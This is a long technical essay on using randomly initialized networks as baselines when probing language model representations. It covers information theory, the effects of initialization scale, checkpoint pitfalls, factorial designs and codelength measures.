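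The earliest version of the OLMo-2 model in that test had completed 5,000 of 928,000 training steps. Each step used about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model had already trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. A pattern present at that point could therefore come from training. Only testing the same model at step 0 would show how much of the pattern the architecture produces by itself.

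## Why does an untrained network hold usable information?

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its output vectors still depend on its input, usually so exactly that someone who knew the weights could in principle work out the sentence from them. Whether a small probe can use this information depends on how many dimensions the vectors have and how the architecture mixes words. Random LSTMs and random transformers differ in this respect.

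### Encoding a sentence adds no information

Mutual information measures how much a vector R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left afterwards. If "back" is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, H(T) is 1 bit. A vector that shows which one it is leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, so it contains 1 bit of information about the label.

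The data-processing inequality states that no function f can increase this quantity:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

An encoder with fixed weights is such a function, so its vectors can't contain more information about a label than the sentence itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that BERT's vectors don't contain less either, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors. In that case, some function BERT⁻¹ turns the vectors back into the sentence S, and applying the inequality twice gives

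I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal.

This proof assumes only that vectors never coincide, so it doesn't depend on training. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would coincide with probability zero.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a randomly initialized decoder gives different prompts different vectors with probability 1, and that ordinary training preserves this. The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability 0 of landing in. At least one choice of weights gives the two prompts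 different vectors, which rules out the first case.

The theorem concerns the vector of the last word in a prompt. In a decoder, the vector for "back" therefore identifies "Janet will back" but has no information about "the bill".

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the vectors of trained GPT-2 Small. The algorithm uses the network's weights to test candidate tokens until one produces a matching vector. A probe has only labelled examples, so it may miss information that this algorithm would recover.

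If a trained and a random encoder both preserve all the information in their input, they contain equal information about every label. With a perfect probe and unlimited data, the random encoder's share of gain would be 1 on any task where both encoders beat layer 0. The gaps that researchers measure between such encoders therefore reflect how easily a probe can extract that information. Layer 0, by contrast, has no information about context for a probe to extract.

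### Equal information, unequal scores

Pimentel and colleagues show experimentally how much ease of extraction can matter. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages and estimated how many bits of uncertainty remained. For each estimate, they used the best of 50 probes, each a network with one or more layers. The table shows results for four of the languages. "Arbitrary vectors" are randomly initialized embeddings that the probe can adjust, and fastText embeddings are pretrained.

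| | Training words | Uncertainty before | After arbitrary vectors | After fastText | After BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Arbitrary vectors and fastText vectors both identify the word, so in theory they have the same information about its tag. But the probes did much better with fastText, especially in Tamil, which has the fewest training words of the four languages. Many words in the Tamil test set probably never occurred in training, and a probe can't use an arbitrary vector to predict the tag of a word it hasn't seen.

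BERT's vectors identify both the word and its context, so they can't contain less information than fastText's, and probes should always do at least as well with them. Yet the probes did worse with BERT in Turkish and Tamil, and BERT showed a gain in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to probes that had too little data to learn to identify the word from BERT's vector.

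They concluded that researchers who want to measure information should use the strongest probe they can train, because it gives the tightest estimate. But they also concluded that a perfect probe would reveal only how much context matters for parts of speech in a language, and nothing about the encoder, so they suggested that future work study ease of extraction instead. A random baseline is useful only for studying ease of extraction, because the answer is known in advance when the aim is to measure information. It also follows that stronger probes should narrow the gap between random and trained encoders, as they did for ELMo when Hewitt and Liang added a hidden layer.

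### Why more dimensions help a linear probe

A linear probe for two classes looks for a flat boundary with one class on each side. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points allow such a boundary. For p points in n dimensions, with a boundary through the origin, Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, give his result as

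C(n, p) = 2 · Σ from j = 0 to n−1 of (p−1 choose j)

There are 2^p possible labelings. The formula holds for points in general position, which means any n or fewer of them are linearly independent. Random points almost always satisfy this.

Take the four corners of a square as an example. A line that doesn't have to pass through the origin is equivalent to a plane through the origin in three dimensions, with every point's third coordinate set to 1, so n = 3 and p = 4. By the formula, a line can separate 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. The two exceptions give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. With one more dimension, all 16 labelings are separable.

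For 600 sentences represented as points in general position in 300 dimensions, the formula gives 2^599 linearly separable labelings, exactly half of all labelings. The separable fraction falls sharply as points are added, from nearly all labelings at 500 points to fewer than one in 10,000 at 700. In 4,096 dimensions, every labeling of the 600 points is separable, and the same holds for up to 4,096 points. A wide random encoder can therefore help a linear probe even if the encoder has learned nothing.

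Extra dimensions help only if they aren't weighted sums of the old ones. If the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1), adding x + y as a new coordinate doesn't make the two exceptional labelings separable, but adding x·y does, because it equals 1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other.

The same limit applies to Wieting and Kiela's random projection with mean pooling, whose 4,096-dimensional vectors all lie in a 300-dimensional subspace. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) proved in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the number of separable labelings can't exceed Cover's count for the dimension of the subspace the points span. For 600 sentences, that is at most half of all possible labelings. Exceeding this limit requires a non-linear step, such as taking the maximum over words or applying a function g to each entry of W·x. Pastore and colleagues note that random features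 of the form g(W·x) usually put the points in general position in the larger space.

An experiment in *No Training Required* supports this. When Wieting and Kiela widened their random echo state network from 4,096 to 24,576 dimensions, its accuracy at classifying question types rose from 87.9% to 92.2%. Randomly projecting trained InferSent vectors to the same width changed accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.6%. The wider network added new non-linear features, while the projection only recombined the features InferSent already had.

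### From fitting labels to predicting them

Cover's theorem is about fitting labels, including meaningless ones. In 4,096 dimensions, all labelings of 601 points are separable, so two boundaries that fit the same 600 sentences can give a 601st sentence different labels. To predict labels on new sentences, the probe needs similar sentences to have similar vectors.

Random projections preserve similarity well. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that, for N points and a small error ε, a suitably scaled random matrix A with on the order of ln(N)/ε² rows satisfies

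(1 − ε)·|x − y|² ≤ |A·x − A·y|² ≤ (1 + ε)·|x − y|²

for all pairs of points at once, with high probability. Each row gives a rough estimate of the distance, and adding up many rows averages out the errors. With Wieting and Kiela's weights, 4,096 rows multiply squared distances by about 4.6, and the typical error is only about 2%. If pretraining has put "support" close to "endorse", the two words stay close after the projection.

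Non-linear random features can preserve similarity too. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, in work published in 2008, used features such as

z(x) = √(2/D) · cos(w·x + b)

Here D is the number of features, and each has its own random w and b. The dot product of two such feature vectors approximates a fixed measure of similarity between x and y, for example exp(−|x − y|²/2). A linear model trained on the features then behaves much like a non-linear method that needs more computation. Rahimi and Recht later wrote that they sometimes conclude "that problem was trivial" when random features succeed. Good results from a random encoder could likewise mean either that the random features are powerful or that the task is easy.

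Separability alone can't explain Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results. Their random LSTM represented each word as a 1,000-dimensional vector, so by Cover's formula a linear probe could fit arbitrary labels for only about 2,000 words, far fewer than there are in even 1% of the treebank. Their probe had a hidden layer and could fit more, but to tag new text correctly it still needed vectors that reflected the word and its neighbours in a consistent way. In a recurrent network, this consistency comes from the network's memory.

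### Memory in random recurrent networks

The simplest recurrent memory is a single number that shrinks by a fixed factor at each word:

h(t) = 0.8·h(t−1) + e(t)

The state is then e(t) + 0.8·e(t−1) + 0.64·e(t−2), and so on. A word ten positions back has a weight of 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. With a factor of 0.5, the weight would be about 0.001. With a factor of 1.1, it would be about 2.6, so old words would outweigh new ones.

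A real network has a matrix W_h in place of the factor 0.8. The spectral radius of W_h, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, sets the long-run rate at which traces grow or shrink. If it is below 1, old inputs normally fade. Keeping it below 1 is the usual way to give a network the echo state property, which means that the network's state eventually depends only on the inputs it has received, not on its initial state. This is a rule of thumb and doesn't guarantee the property in every case.

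Random weights preserve word order because each multiplication by W_h turns a word's vector in a new direction as well as shrinking it. A word k positions back reaches the current state after k multiplications, so the trace of "will" one word back differs from its trace two words back. A state with hundreds of numbers can keep such traces apart, at least for recent words, but a single number can't.

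Researchers used this effect long before they probed language models. In reservoir computing, inputs enter a fixed random network, the reservoir, and only a linear output layer learns from data. Echo state networks are one example. A linear probe on a random recurrent encoder has almost the same setup, but it serves as a control rather than a way to solve a task.

Wieting and Kiela's probing results show that random reservoirs preserve information about word order. On a task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, where guessing scores about 50%, their random projections scored 49.8%, their random LSTM 55.2% and their echo state network 62.9%. The echo state network beat trained InferSent, which scored 57.3%, but not SkipThought, which scored 69.4%. Training doesn't always make word order easier to decode, and training on inference puts little pressure on a network to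 keep small changes in order accessible.

Wieting and Kiela wrote that it is unclear whether random LSTMs have the echo state property. A rough calculation suggests that Zhang and Bowman's did. Their weights were small and their biases zero, so each gate would stay near 0.5. For small signals, each step then multiplies the LSTM's memory by approximately

0.5·I + 0.25·U

where I leaves the memory unchanged and U is a 500 by 500 matrix of random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. A matrix like U has a spectral radius of about 1.3, which puts the spectral radius of the whole expression at about 0.82. The slowest-fading traces would keep about 14% of their size after ten words, and most would keep 1% or less. Such a memory favours adjacent words, which are also the most useful ones for tagging.

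Stacking layers lengthens the memory. If a second layer uses the same factor of 0.8 and takes the first layer's states as input, the current word has a weight of 1 in both layers. A word five positions back has a weight of 0.33 in the first layer but 1.97 in the second, because it arrives through six routes. This may be why Zhang and Bowman's probes recovered distant words better from the upper layers, even in untrained networks.

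### What random attention preserves

A transformer retains each word's vector through a residual path rather than a fading memory. For each word, an attention layer computes a weighted average over the words it can attend to and adds the result to the word's own vector, so the original vector passes through unchanged as one term of the sum.

In an untrained network, the attention weights are almost equal. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derived this for a decoder with 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores that determine attention then have a variance of about 0.0079, so a typical weight differs from the average by only about 9%. The first attention layer therefore computes approximately

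y(m) = x(m) + A · (e(1) + … + e(m)) / m

where x(m) is the embedding of word m, e(1) to e(m) are the embeddings after rescaling to a standard size, and A is a random matrix. In BERT, the average runs over the whole sentence instead of stopping at word m.

How well a probe can read the word itself depends on how large the word's embedding is relative to the average. In the decoder that Chi, Fan and colleagues analysed, the average is more than three times as large as the embedding at the twentieth word. BERT rescales its embeddings before the first layer, so by the same formula the average over 20 words would be about 7% as large as the embedding. Each layer would then change the vectors very little, which may be another reason for random multilingual BERT's flat parsing scores.

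A random decoder also preserves each token's identity through many layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's vectors as a few active features, to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In randomized models, a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens.

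The context in the average is harder to use. In BERT, it amounts to an average word vector plus an average position vector, and neither changes if the words swap places. Each word's own vector still includes its own position, but it has little readable information about where the other words were. By the theorem on decoders, that information is rarely lost completely. It remains in the slight unevenness of the attention weights and in the non-linear steps, where it would be hard to find with a small probe.

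An equal average also gives the previous word no more weight than any other, whereas a random LSTM gives it more. This may be why a fully random LSTM beats the most-frequent-tag baseline at predicting parts of speech and a fully random BERT does not.

In a decoder, later layers do change the weights, but not in favour of the previous word. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, modelled each random layer as

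N = (1 − α)·I + α·M

where I stands for the residual path, M averages each word with all earlier ones, and α sets the balance between them. In "Janet will back", two layers with α = 0.5 give the vector for "back" a weight of 0.44 on "back", 0.32 on "Janet" and only 0.24 on "will". "Janet" gets more weight than "will" because it is also part of the average at "will". Without the residual path, the weights would be 0.11, 0.61 and 0.28, and more layers would concentrate them further on "Janet". *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) likewise finds that residual connections can prevent the collapse that attention alone would produce.

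Chowdhury measured how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the last vector of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The first tokens and the last one had the most effect, and those in the middle had the least. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.99. These sensitivity measurements don't show how accurately a probe could recover a token, but they suggest that a random decoder is a poor source of information about nearby words.

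### Word position without position vectors

Some transformers receive no position vectors, yet a probe can still predict a word's position from their activations. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) describes a decoder with 1.3 billion weights trained without position vectors. It predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 (lower is better). Probes found no position information at the first layer, but by the middle layers they predicted word positions about as well as in the model with learned vectors.

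Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask, which stops a decoder from attending to later words, lets the network count how many words came before. They also trained a network like BERT, which has no such mask. Without position information, its perplexity was 147.18, far worse than the 4.06 it reached with learned positions. But all these networks were trained, so the results don't show how much position information the mask provides without training.

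Chi, Fan and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialized decoder with frozen weights. They fed it random vectors in place of words, so that a probe couldn't guess positions from typical word order. A small probe could still predict each vector's position among 512, and did better with more layers. For comparison, always guessing the middle position would miss by 128 positions on average.

The signal comes from averaging. The first word's average includes one vector, the second word's includes two, and so on. Unrelated vectors partly cancel, so the average gets smaller as more of them enter it. Chi, Fan and colleagues showed that each entry of the attention output at position m has a variance of

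d²·σ⁴ / m

where d is the number of entries and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 500 and 501, which makes late positions harder to tell apart. In BERT, every word averages the same number of vectors, so the variance is the same everywhere and provides no clue.

The direction of the averages also contains information about position. Averages at neighbouring positions are similar because they share most of their words. For unrelated word vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions m and n, where m is the earlier, is √(m/n). That gives 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, and 0.82 for 4 and 6.

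*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) measured how often a token's vector was more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens. On sequences from a digit-reversal task, untrained six-layer decoders scored 49% at the embeddings, which is about chance, 97% after one layer, and 99% from the second layer on. Training lowered the score to 91% after one layer and 83% after six. Finding this pattern in a trained decoder is therefore not evidence that training produced it.

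Pythia and Llama represent position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads. Before training, these vectors are random, and rotating them only produces other random vectors, so the attention weights stay nearly equal. Chowdhury found almost the same pattern of influence in untrained Qwen2 with and without the rotations. In untrained models of this kind, information about word order probably comes mostly from the causal mask.

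*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness of random decoders, which the theorem on distinct vectors doesn't cover. Untrained transformers push the vectors of different texts towards one shared direction, which depends on the random seed. The paper traced this to the feed-forward networks, whose activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently, and to the averaging in attention.

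The effect makes an untrained model predict the same token far too often. In one untrained GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token was the top prediction for 10.2% of random 1,024-token texts. The preference was stronger in larger models and, in GPT-2 designs, for longer texts, but it was much weaker in a small Llama-2 design.

The vectors for different texts remain distinct, but their differences become small compared with what they share. A linear probe can subtract the shared part, but the small differences that remain may slow its training, and a penalty on large weights makes them harder to use. A low score on a large random decoder could therefore partly reflect the scale of its vectors. Checking this takes little computation and involves rescaling each entry to the same mean and variance before training the probe.

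## Which parts of the model should be randomised?

A random baseline can keep the trained embeddings or randomise them too, and the gap between it and the trained model measures something different in each case. The gap also depends on the size of the random weights. In one set of experiments, changing their size moved the apparent benefit of training from 2 points to 15.

The table sets out the main options.

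| Design | Kept from the trained model | Redrawn | What the gap to the trained model isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | Embeddings, including position vectors in BERT | Nothing, but the probe gets no higher layer | Everything the higher layers add | Learned weights with the mixing that any network of this design would do |
| Fresh contextual weights | Embeddings | Contextual weights, at a standard starting scale | Learned contextual weights | What the layers learned with how well they fit these embeddings |
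| Orthonormal weights | Embeddings | Contextual weight matrices, as random rotations or reflections | Learned contextual weights | Learning with the difference between a rotation and an ordinary starting matrix |
| Matched mean and variance | Embeddings, and the average and spread of the contextual weights | The individual contextual weights | The arrangement of the learned weights | Leaves out any benefit of the weights' trained size |
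| Everything redrawn | Only the design and the tokenizer | All weights | Everything training taught | Embeddings with contextual weights |
| The model's own checkpoint before training | The design, the tokenizer and the actual starting weights | Nothing | Everything this training run changed | Embeddings with contextual weights, and the design with one particular draw |

Voita and Titov used orthonormal matrices for ELMo. These preserve the length of every vector they multiply, so they avoid the problems that badly scaled weights cause. The multilingual BERT experiment matched the mean and variance of the trained weights, so its random weights keep the size that the weights reached in training.

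Even when all its parameters are random, a network gives different words different vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reset all the parameters of GPT-2 and argued that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on the reset model, because probing is meant to reveal what a model acquired in pretraining. But a probe can also score low because it is too weak to learn which vector belongs to which word. A low score on a fully random network is therefore a sign of a good probe only if the same probe does well on the trained network.

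### Checkpoints from before training

With a checkpoint from step 0, researchers don't have to guess how a model's developers initialized it. Few developers publish one, but the model card for *pythia 70m* lists 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, including step 0. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten sets of checkpoints, each from a different initialization, for each of the five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Researchers can use these sets to measure how much a baseline varies between initializations.

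The files need checking, however. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined three variants of Pythia-160M meant to differ from the original only in their starting weights. Their step 0 files contained different random weights, but at step 1 the weights exactly matched the original model's, so training had evidently started from the original's weights. This matters little for a probing baseline, because the step 0 file still contains a random network with the right architecture. Three other variants, which differ in both starting weights and data order, passed the check on their starting weights.

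A fault in the Pythia-2.8B checkpoints is more serious. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an attempt to repeat the model's training and reports several releases in which the checkpoints for all steps were identical. In one release, they nearly matched the final weights of a sister model. Anyone who loaded "step 0" from that release would have probed a trained network and found almost no benefit from training. EleutherAI, which publishes the models, was fixing the files when the account appeared. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, caught a corrupted set of 2.8B checkpoints by hashing every checkpoint and requiring all the hashes to differ.

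### The scale of the random weights

Without a usable step 0, researchers have to choose how to draw the weights. Wieting and Kiela tested six schemes on their random sentence encoders. Two use uniform distributions, one over a range that shrinks with the network's width and the other between −0.1 and 0.1. A third uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a fourth makes the matrices orthogonal. The other two, Xavier and He initialization, are standard in deep learning and set the scale from the size of each layer. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, He initialization gives a standard deviation of about 0.03.

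The table shows averages over the ten practical tasks, such as classifying reviews and judging similarity. The last column is calculated from the task scores in a second experiment, where the word embeddings were drawn at random by the same scheme as the encoder.

| Scheme | Random projections, GloVe | Random LSTM, GloVe | Random LSTM, random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, range shrinks with width | 81.8 | 81.8 | 74.6 |
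| Uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 69.9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 81.5 | 69.4 | 60.9 |
| Orthogonal | 82.1 | 81.6 | 63.3 |
| He | 81.6 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| Xavier | 82.0 | 81.8 | 66.7 |

The scheme hardly affects random projections on GloVe. Multiplying all of a projection's weights by ten only multiplies the sentence vector by ten, and a linear classifier can compensate for that.

An LSTM is different because it feeds its output back through the same weights and gates. With a standard deviation of 1, the sums that control the gates are probably so large that most gates are fully open or fully shut. A small change in the sentence could then flip them, so similar sentences would get dissimilar vectors. The task scores fit this explanation. Switching from He to unit-variance weights lowers the correlation with human similarity judgements on one test from 69.8 to 33.9, but lowers accuracy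 in classifying question types only from 88.9% to 85.0%.

InferSent, the trained encoder with the same architecture, averages 84.5 on these tasks. Training therefore appears to add 2.2 points over a baseline with He initialization and 15.1 points over one with unit-variance weights. The trained encoder is the same in both comparisons, so the larger gap reflects a badly scaled baseline that exaggerates the benefit of training.

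The scale of the random weights matters in transformers too. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the trained embeddings of several language models and replaced the weights inside the transformer blocks with random ones, at scales from 0.005 to 1, in 156 runs. For each document, they measured how far its average vector lay from those of other documents, relative to the spread of its own token vectors, and how many directions that spread covered. A document's token vectors mostly bunched together at small scales, while at large scales they mostly scattered in many directions and documents became hard to tell apart. Between these extremes, the deeper layers came close to those of eight trained models. Song and colleagues did not run syntactic probes, but a probe would probably have trouble with vectors from either extreme.

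*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* fitted a linear model on GPT-2's vectors to predict brain scans of people reading sentences. An untrained GPT-2 with Hugging Face's default initialization predicted the scans well above chance, but one with all its weights drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 did no better than chance.

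This seems odd because 0.02 is also the usual figure for most of GPT-2's weight matrices. The cause may be a smaller set of parameters, the multipliers that rescale the network's vectors at every layer. These normally start at 1. If "all weights" included them, they would have started near 0 and almost erased the signal.

Initialization scale differs between the components of a transformer, so one number can't describe it. For their untrained GPT-2 models, Li and colleagues used 0.02 for most matrices but divided it by √(2L), where L is the number of layers, for those that write into the residual path. With 24 layers, that gives about 0.003. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) reports that Pythia's starting scale also differs between components.

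### Random embeddings

Wieting and Kiela found that pretrained word embeddings added 5.4 points on average, comparing the best random encoder with GloVe to the best one with random embeddings on each task. The gain was 9.3 points on one set of film reviews but only 0.9 on paraphrases. They explain that a word's random vector is useless for classifying a review if the word never occurred in training, but when comparing two sentences, it can still show that both contain the same word.

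Comparing the best encoders hides how much the gain from GloVe depends on the initialization scheme. When the scheme is the same for both kinds of embeddings, replacing random embeddings with GloVe raises the random LSTM's score by about 7 points under the shrinking uniform scheme and 18 under the orthogonal one. The orthogonal and Xavier schemes probably make the random embeddings tiny, because they set the scale from the size of the whole embedding table, which has a row for every word. With either scheme, the LSTM scored exactly 63.8% on product reviews in every draw, which suggests that the classifier always gave the same answer. Much of the 18-point gain therefore seems to come from the size of the random embeddings rather than from what GloVe learned about words.

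The width of the embeddings also matters. Wieting and Kiela's 5.4-point figure excludes an encoder that only pools random 4,096-dimensional embeddings. This encoder beat the random LSTM and the random projections, which both started from random 300-dimensional embeddings. GloVe's advantage over this encoder's best scores is only about 3.9 points.

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of random transformer on 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe predicts one grammatical feature of a marked word, such as the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". The probe has one hidden layer of 50 units and takes a learned mixture of all the model's layers as input. It trains on 2,000 sentences, and no marked word occurs in both the training and test sets. The table gives average accuracy (%) for multilingual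 BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text.

| | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Everything random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Trained layer 0 alone | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |

Acs and colleagues concluded that probes on the random models rely on word identity. Masking the two words on each side of the marked word, or shuffling the whole sentence, changed these probes' accuracy by less than one point. The marked words in the test set are new to the probe, so it must have used pieces of words rather than memorised whole ones. Multilingual BERT splits the marked words into 3.1 pieces on average, and the probe nearly always gets the vector of the last piece, which often contains the grammatical ending. Even a fully random model therefore benefits from a tokenizer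 built from real text.

Random layers also make it harder for a probe to read the words. Trained layer 0 alone scores 6.5 and 7.5 points higher than the versions with random layers, although Acs and colleagues describe the random models' scores as matching those of their embeddings. The share of gain is therefore negative for both models, at about −0.6 and −0.8.

They decided not to use random models as baselines because a probe on such a model picks up only simple patterns such as word identity. But a baseline is useful for measuring what simple patterns can achieve. A better objection is that stronger baselines exist. A small LSTM that reads the sentence letter by letter, trained only on the probe's 2,000 sentences, averaged 85.0%. Multilingual BERT beats this LSTM by 5.4 points, but beats the version of itself with random layers by 16.9.

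### Separating the parts with a factorial design

Replacing the embeddings of a fully random multilingual BERT with trained ones adds 6.5 points, and then replacing the contextual weights adds another 16.9. These contributions could differ if the contextual weights were replaced first. Measuring that requires a fourth network, with trained contextual weights and random embeddings, which Acs and colleagues did not test. If it scored 67.0%, the same as the fully random model, the contextual weights would add nothing and the embeddings would add all 23.4 points.

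A factorial design tests every combination. The example below uses invented accuracies.

| | Random contextual weights | Trained contextual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 60 | 66 |
| Trained embeddings | 72 | 90 |

Which part of the model appears to matter more depends on the order in which the parts are randomised. Randomising the contextual weights first lowers the score from 90 to 72, and then randomising the embeddings lowers it to 60, so the contextual weights appear to contribute 18 points and the embeddings 12. In the opposite order, the embeddings appear to contribute 24 points (90 to 66) and the contextual weights only 6 (66 to 60).

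They disagree because the parts interact. Trained embeddings alone add 12 points to the fully random network and trained contextual weights alone add 6, but together they add 30. The extra 12 points need both parts, and each order gives all of them to whichever part it randomises first. Averaging the two orders splits them equally:

embeddings: (12 + 24) / 2 = 18

contextual weights: (18 + 6) / 2 = 12

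This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's earnings among its members. Acs and colleagues used it on their trained models to estimate how much each neighbouring word contributes to a prediction. Shapley values always add up to the total, here 30 points. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, so a paper should also report its size, here 12 points.

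Position information can be a third part. With embeddings E, position P and contextual weights W, there are eight networks and six orders. Writing v(EP) for the score when only E and P are in place, and v(none) when no part is, the average contribution of the embeddings is

⅓·[v(E) − v(none)] + ⅙·[v(EP) − v(P)] + ⅙·[v(EW) − v(W)] + ⅓·[v(EPW) − v(PW)]

The number of networks doubles with each added part, but eight is manageable because none of them needs new pretraining.

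Position should be treated separately because it can produce high scores without any training. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that the length of each sentence and its place in the passage fully accounted for how well untrained GPT2-XL predicts brain scans. The model's position vectors were random, but they still gave sentences in the same place similar vectors, so randomising position vectors doesn't remove position information.

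In BERT, giving every position the same vector removes word order completely. In a decoder, deleting the position vectors isn't enough, because averaging over earlier words also reveals position, as Chi, Fan and colleagues showed. Shuffling the words before they enter the network removes useful order more reliably, and it works for LSTMs too.

The harder problem is that some combinations are unnatural. Trained contextual weights have adapted to the embeddings they were trained with, so a low score with random embeddings may reflect the mismatch rather than how little the weights learned. If the mismatch lowered the score of 66 in the example to 60, the averaged contribution of the contextual weights would fall from 12 points to 9. Random layers on top of trained embeddings cause a milder version of the same problem.

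Training the rest of the model around the frozen part avoids the mismatch. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) froze the random inner layers of a transformer and trained only its embeddings and output layer, so the embeddings could adapt to those layers. However, this tests how well training can make use of a random network, not how much information an existing model's embeddings already contain. For a large language model, it would also require a new pretraining run.

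### Choosing and reporting a baseline

The right baseline depends on the claim.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Did training make the property easier to read at all? | The trained model with its own step 0, or with a full redraw by the same initialization |
| Did the contextual layers learn anything useful? | The trained model with fresh contextual weights on the same embeddings, and with layer 0 |
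| Does the design help before training? | Fresh contextual weights with layer 0, on the same embeddings |
| What do the trained embeddings add? | Trained with random embeddings of the same width and scale, under the same random layers |
| Does the score depend on word order? | The same network on normal and shuffled sentences |

For the second question, the trained model has to beat the stronger of the two baselines. On the morphology tasks, the stronger baseline is layer 0, and using it reduces multilingual BERT's advantage from 16.9 points to 10.4. A simpler control, such as Decay0, which averages neighbouring word vectors without a network, may be stronger still.

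A paper should give the distribution and scale of each kind of random weight, including biases and the multipliers that rescale vectors. If the trained model's initialisation scheme is unknown, the paper should test random baselines at several scales and compare the trained model with the best one. It should also state whether the baseline's word and position embeddings are trained, random or absent.

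Researchers who report the trained model's best layer should also report the random network's best layer, choosing both in the same way on data outside the test set. Probes often perform best on the lower layers of a random network, so comparing the two networks at a middle layer where the trained model does best can exaggerate the gap between them.

A paper should report how many random networks it drew and how much their scores varied. Wieting and Kiela drew five for each setting. With GloVe, scores usually varied by less than a point, but the standard deviation for question types was as high as 1.7, and it reached 4.2 with random embeddings. Over five draws, the corresponding standard errors are about 0.8 and 1.9 points, as large as many differences between encoders.

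*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used only one random seed to search for 175 interpretable features in untrained copies of three models. It found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B but 11 in Mistral 7B, and suggested that Mistral's smaller vocabulary was partly responsible. With one seed per model, the difference could also be due to chance.

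## Does description length separate trained from random encoders?

A probe with plenty of labelled data can be nearly as accurate on a random encoder as on a trained one. Voita and Titov proposed measuring codelength instead. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the encoder's vectors, including any bits used to send the probe. In their ELMo experiments, sending the labels took fewer bits with the first trained layer than with the first random layer on all seven tasks. The size of the difference depends on the kind of code and on the scale used to compare codelengths.

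### Sending labels with a probe

The method comes from information theory, and *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to deep networks. A sender has a set of inputs and their labels, and has to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the inputs. In probing, the inputs are the encoder's vectors.

The simplest method ignores the vectors and uses the same number of bits for every label. For n labels from K classes, this uniform code takes n·log₂K bits. With 48 parts of speech, that is about 5.6 bits per label.

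A probe can shorten the message. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The total for all the labels is

L = −Σ log₂ p(y(i) | x(i))

where x(i) is a vector and y(i) its label. This is the loss that researchers normally minimise when they train a probe.

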